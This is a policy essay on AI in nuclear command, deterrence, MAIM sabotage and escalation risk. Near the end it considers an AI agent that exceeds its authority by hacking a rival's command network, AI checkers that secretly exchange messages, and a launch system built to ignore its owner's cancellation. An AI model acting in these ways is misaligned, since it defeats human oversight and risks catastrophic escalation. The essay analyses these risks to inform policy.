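In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had publicly agreed to the principle with the United States. According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear state except North Korea and Israel has now said in some form that people will stay in control of such decisions.

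The promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. This includes warning and intelligence, at least when they are critical to the decision. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision, so a state could comply with it while AI produced the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options.

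American law supports the principle without strictly enforcing it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, but it attaches no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned federal funding for an autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to the discretion of whoever decides what is appropriate.

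Russia's position is harder to assess. Its promise of human control fits the usual account of Perimeter but is hard to reconcile with Khalin's description of an automatic mode, unless Russian leaders think that having a person switch the system on during a crisis is enough control.

North Korea has moved the other way, adopting a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't explain what "automatic" means. The term may refer to standing orders for officers, which would require no AI and perhaps very little technology.

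In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten voted against, but those included the United States and Russia. Both governments had accepted some version of human control, so their votes suggest that they object less to the principle than to other states defining or supervising it.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Washington in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control." The American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement has no means of verification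 or enforcement. It resembles a Cold War confidence-building measure, which helps rivals avoid misunderstandings without limiting their weapons.

Experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have proposed more specific rules. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. The Straits Times reports that if an autonomous system launched one by mistake, the victim might have minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents, a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warns that without one, the two countries could use the same words to justify very different amounts of automation.

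### Why human control is hard to verify

Arms inspectors usually verify a promise by measuring or counting something physical. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, one banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the other allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will leave a decision to people.

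Inspectors could confirm that a command post has an officer and a key. They would have much more trouble proving that the software has no other path to a launch, or that the state won't add one after they leave. Nuclear command systems are also among a state's best-kept secrets, because an enemy who understood them might learn how to disable them. A physical switch that only a person can close would be easier to inspect, but a rival would still have to trust that every launch signal passes through it.

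Even perfect verification of the switch would not show how the officer uses it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether human control means much when leaders depend on assessments that AI has produced, or when AI has sped up events so much that people need it to keep pace. Suppose a warning leaves six minutes before impact, and AI takes one of them to prepare an assessment and a recommended response. The president has five minutes left, but can't examine the sensor data or find out how the system weighed it. In practice he can accept the recommendation, reject it or do nothing.

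That choice can still be valuable. Petrov needed only one fact, the small number of missiles, to doubt his satellites. A president may know that relations with the supposed attacker are calm, or that its leader is on a state visit, and can give this more weight than the software does. But a person adds little protection if their only information comes from the AI and their orders are to act on it. Podvig made this point when he said that an operator who turns a key at a red light is like a wire.

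Governments could test whether human control would stop a launch based on a false AI warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, through misunderstanding or without authorization. A review that covered AI could include exercises in which the system gives a convincing but false warning. Reviewers would record how often officers reject the warning and how long they take. If nearly all the officers approved a launch, requiring human approval would add very little safety. Rival states could share their test methods without sharing the results or the software.

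This would begin to meet the call in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. But even a well-trained officer would not have time to investigate a warning that leaves three minutes to respond.

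## Other deterrents that AI might make possible

AI could change deterrence even if it had no part in nuclear launch decisions. It might run new weapons or help people design them. It might also find weapons that their owners had counted on keeping hidden, or give rivals a new reason to attack each other.

### When the nuclear pattern would recur

The nuclear record suggests five conditions under which a deterrent could lead to a global catastrophe that its owner did not want:

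1. The harm spreads far beyond the target.
2. The owner fears losing the power to retaliate.
3. Carrying out the threat would be irrational once it has failed to deter.
4. Response times are short.
5. Rivals cannot verify each other's systems.

A failure becomes global only if the harm spreads. A state that fears losing its power to retaliate has a reason to protect that power from the enemy. If carrying out a threat would be irrational, the state making it has a reason to make backing down difficult. Both reasons favor retaliation that is hard to stop. Short response times leave little chance to catch a false alarm. Rivals that can't inspect each other's systems tend to assume the worst, which worsens the security dilemma.

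A deterrent can be dangerous without meeting all five. A British missile submarine, for example, has hours or days to respond, but a mistaken launch could still kill millions of people. The list also comes from a single historical case, so it is more useful for comparing new deterrents with nuclear ones than for predicting disasters.

### Drones with fixed red lines

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of warring drone fleets begins with a decline in trade. Robots and cheap solar power let countries make more of what they need at home, so each has less to lose from a quarrel with its neighbors. Governments expect others to see them as expendable, so they arm themselves. They replace soldiers with drones, which cost less and put fewer of their own people at risk. People control the fleets remotely at first, but AI takes over almost entirely because it is far better at directing tens of millions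 of drones at once.

The red lines that leaders then write into the drones' code work as a commitment device of the kind Schelling described. But each automatic counterattack crosses a more serious red line set by the other side, and the drones keep fighting even as the people they were meant to defend die out.

The number of counterattacks in such a chain depends on k, the average number of new red lines that each one crosses. If k is below 1, one incident leads on average to 1 / (1 − k) counterattacks, including the first, which is two when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, only the supply of drones limits the expected number. Slightly tighter rules could therefore turn a skirmish into a war. Neither government could work out k from its own code, because k depends just as much on the other side's red lines.

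Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why a government couldn't recall its drones. One likely obstacle is that the first to do so would be exposed to an enemy fleet that was still attacking. An enemy would also try to forge the recall signal, so designers would have a reason to make the drones slow to respond to it.

Fixed red lines would also waste an advantage of drones. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An automatic response would have left him no time to reconsider.

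The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, in which a war among drone fleets kills almost everyone. Drones don't drift into neutral countries as fallout or smoke can, so the war could kill nearly everyone only if nearly every country joined it or starved because of it, or if the fighting led to nuclear war. Starvation abroad is less likely in this scenario than it would be today, because its countries have become self-sufficient.

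Trading programs have already set off a small chain reaction in the stock market. According to the American market regulators' report on the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

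The crash is good evidence that programs can each follow their instructions and together produce a result their owners did not want, but it is much weaker evidence about war. The exchange had authority over all the traders and could stop them at once, but nobody has that authority over warring states. The markets also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas nobody can reverse the deaths in a war. War might be easier to stop in one respect, because drones that stopped attacking would help to end the fighting, whereas some trading firms made the crash worse by switching off their programs, which left fewer buyers.

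Critch and Tsimerman call the drone war intentional omnicide because it began with an intent to kill somebody. Their one unintentional scenario begins without that intent. Robots gradually take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. By the same rule, a nuclear war that began with a false alarm would count as intentional, since governments aim nuclear weapons at people.

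### Biological weapons as a threat of last resort

A contagious disease could spread far beyond its target without further decisions by the attacker. It could also return to the country that released it, so almost any government would have strong reasons not to release it. A weak state might still want to be able to threaten a release if it feared invasion and had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large industrial plants, which AI can't easily replace. For biological weapons, expertise has been a larger part of the obstacle, and AI might supply some of it.

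The robotics company in Critch and Tsimerman's other war scenario keeps its pathogen secret until releasing it. The governments don't know about the weapon when they attack, so it can't deter them. Announcing the pathogen might have deterred them, but it might also have led them to attack sooner.

The Soviet Union hid its own biological weapons on a much larger scale. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It then expanded its secret program through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The program employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the program's scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist,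 defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

This history doesn't fit the six-step argument well. The Soviet government built weapons that might have killed people around the world, and nothing suggests that it wanted humanity dead. But it can't have built them mainly for deterrence, because it kept them secret, and enemies can't be deterred by weapons they don't know about. Ken Alibek, a former second-in-command at Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the military intended contagious agents for use against distant enemies in a total war.

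Fear of American cheating may explain more. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American program. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, they had reason to think they were only matching the United States. Secrecy and mistrust can therefore lead a state to develop a world-threatening capability, with deterrence playing little part.

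The 1972 treaty is also evidence of restraint. The United States had a large offensive program when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it destroyed its stockpile without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. More than 180 countries have joined the treaty, and no government has openly based its defense on the threat of a pandemic. Biological weapons are slow and hard to control, which makes them unattractive to most armed forces.

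But nuclear weapons made the American decision easier. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled the president saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons couldn't rely on that threat. The treaty also has no inspectors, so countries that honor it have no reliable way to know whether their rivals do.

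### AI that threatens second-strike forces

AI could also make existing nuclear weapons more dangerous by making them easier to destroy. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the United States and the Soviet Union gave preemption a lower priority in their war plans because they believed either side could retaliate after a first strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers ways AI could undermine this belief. Better sensing could create a "transparent ocean" that reveals where missile submarines are, and AI could track mobile missile launchers on land. An attacker might also use AI to disrupt the enemy's command system so that the surviving weapons never receive an order.

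Suppose a state needs 400 warheads to reach their targets, and it comes to expect that only 5 percent of its warheads would survive a first strike, instead of 50 percent. If the other losses are the same as in the earlier example, it now needs 12,500 warheads instead of 1,250. Few states could afford so many, and the enemy might find the new ones just as easily. Launching on warning or automating more of the steps to retaliation would be much cheaper. One country's use of AI could therefore lead another to automate its nuclear forces, even if the first country left its own launch decisions entirely to people.

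The fear can have this effect even if the AI doesn't work. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a RAND working group's warning that AI analysis of sensor data and public information could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, and that they might then take drastic steps to keep up with the United States. A government would find it hard to check whether the fear was justified, because an enemy that could track its submarines would keep that secret.

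There is good reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible, because such a strike must be almost perfect. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time. With 200 mobile launchers, even a 99 percent chance for each gives only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. But the chances might not be independent. A sensor that can detect one submarine may also detect others of the same design, which would make complete success more likely than calculated here.

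In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence (an AI better than people in every field of strategic importance) could disarm a nuclear state. Nuclear command systems are hard to disable by cyberattack because governments can keep them off outside networks. More speculative methods, such as miniature drones that block missile launch mechanisms, could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

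Militaries have had mixed success at finding hidden missiles and submarines. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's official survey couldn't confirm that they had destroyed even one. But Austin Long and Brendan Green concluded in 2015 that American intelligence had been much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than scholars had assumed. Sensors have improved since the Cold War, and AI can sort through far more of their data. AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons, for example by planning less predictable movements or making decoys more convincing.

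A 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives should deter almost any attack. But the country that owns the submarines may focus on the 60 percent chance of losing them all, and decide it is too dangerous to wait when a warning comes.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect fear of a disarming strike to produce a different kind of deterrence. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, so the rivals would threaten to sabotage its AI project before it got that far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They predict that major powers will soon be in this situation, and they recommend ways to make it stable, such as telling rivals in advance which projects would provoke sabotage. Their clearest example of such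 a project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

MAIM targets data centers and AI models instead of populations, so it isn't a doomsday threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also stresses that it relies on preemption. Sabotage could stop the project a state fears, while nuclear retaliation comes too late to stop the attack that provoked it. A state would therefore have a reason to carry out its threat and wouldn't need a machine to make it credible. MAIM also isn't strictly an AI-enabled deterrent, since a state could carry it out with spies and ordinary missiles.

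Sabotage could still escalate. Delaney lists what China might do to slow an American AI project, starting with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables. More extreme steps are assassinating leading researchers, firing conventional missiles at data centers, and using nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure or high above the United States to destroy its electronics. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. The United States could also be the first to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

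Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone, as Hendrycks and Khoja report. They argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Let W be the value of winning the race, m the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C whatever successful sabotage costs the state beyond the loss of the prize. Racing is better than stopping if

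(1 − m) × W > m × C.

If winning is worth 100 and sabotage succeeds 90 percent of the time, the state will race unless C, its loss when sabotage succeeds, is more than about 11. If C is zero, only sabotage that is certain to succeed will deter it. Wasted spending on data centers counts toward C, but a government that expects to dominate the world may consider that loss small.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats could steer the state away from the most dangerous methods, and protecting its data centers would use up resources. If it ignored every warning, its rivals could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what those steps would be. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and that could turn a limited threat to computers into a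 threat of war.

MAIM also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that counting chips and data centers could miss an important advance in algorithms. He cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025. The United States could also make the opposite mistake and sabotage China over a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service. Arnold worries most that each side will expect the other to attack once a breakthrough seems close, and so decide to attack first.

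Wildeford and Delaney add that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A state could advance in small steps without ever giving its rival a clear occasion to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI, worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. That older proposal, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mentions, would also work only if outsiders could detect dangerous progress in time.

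Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years. They also think unclear lines can deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger by encouraging verification and gradual escalation.

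The danger of preventive war exists even without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists such a war among the catastrophic risks of AI because a state that believes AGI would let a rival dominate it has an incentive to attack, even if the belief is wrong. But if MAIM led governments to regard sabotage of data centers as normal, they might also be quicker to attack by mistake. Verification would reduce that risk only if it were in place before a crisis.

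MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, whereas nuclear rivals are safer when each can protect its retaliatory forces. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage it. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high, the same as in an all-out American race for superintelligence, but the risk of losing control of AI as lower, because development would be slower.

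Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted, and a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully but the United States does not back down. The second outcome wouldn't necessarily mean war, and the numbers are one analyst's guesses, but it is not much less likely than the first.

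Some analysts want to make threats of preventive war unnecessary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled military advances, whoever develops advanced AI first. A government that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack before the rival pulled ahead.

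### Which cases meet the conditions

| Condition | Drones with red lines | Biological last resort | AI against second-strike forces | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads far beyond the target | Only if the war itself spreads | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Yes | Only if it leads to a wider war |
| Owner fears losing the power to retaliate | Not in the scenario | Plausible for a weak state | Yes | Yes, which is a motive for sabotage |
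| Irrational to carry out afterwards | More so as the war grows | Yes | Yes, if only revenge remains | No, for limited sabotage |
| Short response times | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed, from days to years |
| Rivals cannot verify | Probably | Yes | Yes | Largely |

Only AI that threatens second-strike forces clearly meets all five conditions, mainly because the weapons that would do the harm already exist. The arsenals, the false alarms and Perimeter are documented. An AI that could find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher is still hypothetical, but rivals might respond to the fear of one.

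The drone war is entirely hypothetical, and the flash crash is evidence only for the part of it in which automated systems trigger one another. The Soviet program shows that a state would build biological weapons in secret, but there is no comparable evidence that a state would use the threat of a pandemic as a deterrent.

MAIM is a prediction about what governments would do. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Those efforts show that a state may attack a rival's technology before it becomes a weapon. But the United States, China and Russia could each respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

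## Whether catastrophe needs neither misaligned AI nor anyone who wants it

Most of the deterrents that AI might make possible would belong to governments that want to be safe and do not want a global catastrophe. People who regard misaligned AI as the main danger often start from the same observation.

### The argument from rarity

Yudkowsky (2006) made an early version of this argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, writing that "not many people would prefer to destroy the world." He pointed out that companies, governments and reckless scientists all need a world in which to pursue profit, order or tenure. He concluded that if people do destroy the Earth, they will probably do it by mistake.

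That conclusion covers mistakes of every kind, including a nuclear war started by a false alarm. It points to misaligned AI in particular only if mistakes with AI are much more likely to be fatal than other mistakes. Christiano's doubt that humanity will kill itself with physical technologies is a premise of this sort. The online essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* disputes the priority of alignment. One reader defended that priority, arguing that abuse of AI could keep humanity from ever facing the problem of controlling superintelligence only if it caused an existential catastrophe first. The reader thought abuse of weaker AI was unlikely to do that much damage.

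The best reason for treating misaligned AI separately is probably that people who don't want a catastrophe will usually stop when they see they are causing one, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would carry on and resist anyone who tried to stop it. But deterrents are an exception, because a state that wants its threat believed has a reason to make stopping hard. A government that launches its missiles in response to a warning of attack may discover that the warning was false only after the missiles are in flight.

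### How rare the desire is

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) argued that most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, because their goals require living people. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East, and neither could have done so by wiping out humanity. Torres applied the same reasoning to states. North Korea's leaders might use nuclear weapons, but if they are rational they would avoid an all-out exchange, since a nuclear winter could ruin harvests and weaken their control of their own territory.

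The exceptions include believers who hope to bring on an apocalypse, environmental extremists who think the rest of nature would be better off without us, and killers who want to take as many people with them as they can. A strict negative utilitarian, who thinks morality is only about reducing suffering, might also conclude that a world without people would be best.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) thought that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they thought a person acting alone would find this much harder than a group would, and that few ideologies could persuade a group to try. The ambitions of such people have so far vastly exceeded their abilities. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the likelihood that terrorism will cause existential harm to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium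 term".

One of their main examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people. The cult had sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its leader believed it had to incite the coming apocalypse. But its aims are open to dispute. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and then rebuild.

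The number of people who have wanted a catastrophe also depends on how much destruction counts as one. Torres (2023) distinguished four aims in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs to scientists and executives, wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. More people have wanted a global catastrophe than have wanted extinction, though both groups seem to be tiny.

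Nobody has measured how many people hold such wishes, and those who hold them have a reason to hide it. The evidence about people with the means is better because there are so few of them. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, an online chart of dangerous actors, lists the superpowers among those that already have the technology to destroy humanity, and the Islamic State among those that are willing but lack the technology. Torres would dispute the second example, but the general pattern seems right.

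### Why rarity does not settle the probability

The chance of a catastrophe depends on how many actors could cause one and how likely each is to do so, for whatever reason. Torres illustrated this in 2016 with an invented case in which 500 people, out of a population of 10 billion, each have a doomsday button. Nobody wants to press it, but each has a 1 percent chance per decade of doing so by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is

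1 − 0.99^500,

or about 99 percent per decade. If only nine states had the button, with the same error rate, the chance would still be nearly 9 percent. By contrast, suppose that a thousand people want everyone dead but each has only a one-in-a-billion chance per decade of managing it. Together they add about one in a million.

These error rates are made up, so they can't show how large the real risk is, but they do show why a survey of motives isn't enough to judge it. Torres also saw no sign that people of good character make fewer mistakes.

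In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways a new technology could devastate civilization. He assumed a world much like ours, in which governments can't reliably stop every crime, no global authority can resolve the most serious conflicts between states, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. If a technology made mass destruction cheap and easy, these few would be enough to cause the devastation.

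In the other case, which Bostrom called "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilization and face incentives to do so. His example was a military technology that makes war more destructive and gives a greater advantage to whoever attacks first. A government in this position could strike without wanting devastation if it believed that waiting would be worse.

Bostrom set his threshold at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or an equally bad event. He left open whether such a technology exists, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The argument from rarity leaves out his distinction between the few who want destruction and the powerful who have reasons to risk it. That distinction fits false alarms less well, because a government that keeps its missiles ready has an incentive to accept a risk but none to devastate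 anything.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that some of AI's effects, such as its possible effects on nuclear deterrence, fit neither of the usual categories, misuse and accident. They proposed also considering structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. AI could, for example, make rivals believe that whoever falls behind will lose everything, or that they must choose between a safe system and a fast one.

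Railways may have had such an effect in 1914. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that the European powers had relied on the threat of mobilization to deter each other, and that their railway schedules turned mobilization into war. The German plan did not allow a mobilized army to wait, because success depended on attacking through Belgium at once. The trains ran properly, and nobody misused them. Many historians reject this account because they think German leaders wanted a war or knowingly gambled on one. If they are right, the schedules were not the main cause, though they still left the other governments less time to respond.

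The few people who do want a catastrophe could also exploit states' deterrents. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought that terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons of their own to threaten humanity. Terrorists would instead have to set off states' arsenals, by breaking into a command system, feeding false data to its sensors or staging an attack that seems to come from a rival. Kallenborn and Ackerman expected this risk to grow if states let AI launch nuclear weapons on its own. A faked missile warning would be more dangerous with the fast American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed than with Perimeter.

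### Who intended what in three wars

Imagine three wars between two nuclear states, A and B. Each state uses AI to run part of its deterrent, and in each war the smoke from burning cities causes a famine that kills a billion people in other countries.

In one war, A attacks, and B's AI retaliates as its government had instructed. A's leaders intended to destroy B's forces, perhaps because they believed that B was about to strike. B's leaders intended to destroy A if it attacked. Much of the killing is therefore deliberate, and it would be wrong to say that nobody wanted the war. The case fits the conclusion of the six-step argument only because that conclusion is about the global result, and nobody wanted the famine.

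Now suppose that A does nothing, and B's AI mistakes sunlight on clouds for missiles and fires. B's leaders meant to retaliate only if attacked, so the launch doesn't carry out even that conditional intention, and until it happens no one in either country means to kill anyone that day. But B's leaders accepted the risk when they chose a system that could fire on a warning, and they should have known from the record of close calls that the risk was real. Once B's missiles land, A retaliates against a real attack, so the war soon involves deliberate killing too.

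In the last war, A sinks one of B's ships, and B bombs the port the attackers sailed from. A then disables B's satellites. B can no longer see what A is doing, so it uses a few nuclear weapons against A's fleet, and the exchange spreads to cities. Each government intends its own steps and expects them to make the other back down. The AI on each side recommends whatever seems best for its own government after the enemy's last move. No sensor fails, and no AI acts against its instructions. If each step carries a 5 percent chance that events get out of control, ten steps carry about a 40 percent chance, though no single decision looks riskier than 5 percent to the leader making it.

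Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, all three wars would count as intentional. But AI that did exactly what its government wanted would have prevented at most one of them, the war that began with the false alarm.

### Whether firing on a false alarm is misalignment

B's leaders wanted their machine to retaliate for an attack, but it started a war when no attack had happened. A critic could say that an AI that acts so far from its owners' wishes is misaligned by definition. The rough definition that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use seems to support the critic, since under it a system is aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend.

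Under Christiano's definition, whether the machine was misaligned depends on why it fired, since an honest mistake doesn't count as misalignment. But if its orders were to fire whenever two sensors agreed, and it fired despite good evidence that both were wrong, it followed the letter of its orders against their purpose, like the game-playing system that kept chasing the coin. Better alignment would prevent that kind of launch, but not honest mistakes about what the sensors show.

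Suppose B's president sees that nothing has exploded and orders the system to stop. The system is a commitment device, and its builders may have told it to ignore such an order, because an enemy could forge one or a frightened president could lose his nerve. It would then carry out the government's earlier instructions even though the government no longer wants it to.

It is reasonable to call that machine misaligned with its owner's present intention. The critic is right in that sense, and the conclusion of the six-step argument needs different wording. But the engineers succeeded in building the machine the government asked for, one that would ignore the government's second thoughts. The usual remedy for misalignment, more research on how to make AI do what its builders intend, would not help here because it would make such a machine easier to build.

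When an owner changes an order, an AI that tries to do what he wants has to follow either the old order or the new one. Sometimes it should follow the old one. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release while the Sirens sing. The song clouds his judgment, so he has reason to thank the crew afterwards. But a president who cancels a launch after a false alarm knows more than he did when he gave the original order. After a real attack, the original order has already failed to prevent the attack, which was its purpose, and this is why Kavka thought that carrying it out would be wrong. The president would have no reason to be grateful in either case if the machine ignored his cancellation.

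An intent-aligned AI should therefore serve the present intention, provided it comes freely from someone with the authority to give the order. A forged or extorted order doesn't express the owner's intention, so the AI could refuse it without being disloyal. If the leaders are dead, they have no present intention to serve, so the AI could follow their last instructions, as a British submarine commander would, or pass the decision to surviving officers, as Perimeter does by most accounts.

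A threat that leaders can cancel is weaker than one they can't, but it may still be strong enough to deter. In the earlier example, the attacker stood to gain 10 and lose 1,000, so any chance of retaliation above 1 percent deterred it. Even if it believed the victim's leaders would cancel the retaliation nine times out of ten, it would face an expected loss of 100. The loss of credibility matters more when a state threatens nuclear war to defend an ally or keep a conquest. If the enemy already puts the chance of nuclear use at only 5 percent, a nine-in-ten chance of cancellation would reduce it to half a percent, which is too low to deter. States whose threats go furthest beyond self-defense therefore have the most to gain from a machine that can't be called off.

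### AI agents that exceed their authority

Misaligned AI could still make a deterrent more dangerous. Suppose a government has several AI systems check each other's warnings and tells them to work separately. If they exchanged messages anyway, an error in one could spread to the others, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence that a warning was correct.

An AI agent might also exceed its authority in order to do its task better. For example, an agent asked to estimate a rival's readiness for war might break into the rival's command network to get a better answer, and the rival could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

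A war that began with such an intrusion would result partly from misalignment. An agent that stayed within its orders would remove this cause, but the rival's missiles would still be on alert and the rival's leaders would still have only minutes to decide. The government might also order the same intrusion itself. Soviet and American warning systems produced their worst known false alarms without modern AI.

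### Whether deterrence and loyal AI prevent more harm than they cause

Deterrence may have saved more lives than it has put at risk. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" and attributed it partly to nuclear weapons. But the political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the peace without them.

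Suppose that a century without nuclear weapons would carry a 50 percent chance of a world war that kills 100 million people, which is 50 million expected deaths. If nuclear deterrence prevents that war but carries a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion, expected deaths rise to 100 million. If the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent, they fall to 40 million. Expected deaths are the same with or without deterrence at 2.5 percent, and nobody can estimate the real chance that precisely.

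Someone who thinks the benefits of deterrence outweigh its risks can still accept the six-step argument, because the best available policy can still eventually lead to catastrophe. They would want to make deterrents safer, whereas a critic of deterrence would want to abolish them. The case for deterrence is weaker when applied to new kinds of automation. If an existing force already deters an attack, a machine that makes retaliation slightly more certain prevents few additional wars but may considerably increase the chance of an accident.

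Loyal AI might also help governments avoid war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rivals often fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting, because they hide how strong and determined they are and can't trust each other to keep an agreement. AI could help with both problems. A good adviser might have told Soviet leaders in 1983 that the American government was probably as afraid as they were. An AI that both sides had inspected could examine secret records and report only whether a state had kept to a treaty.

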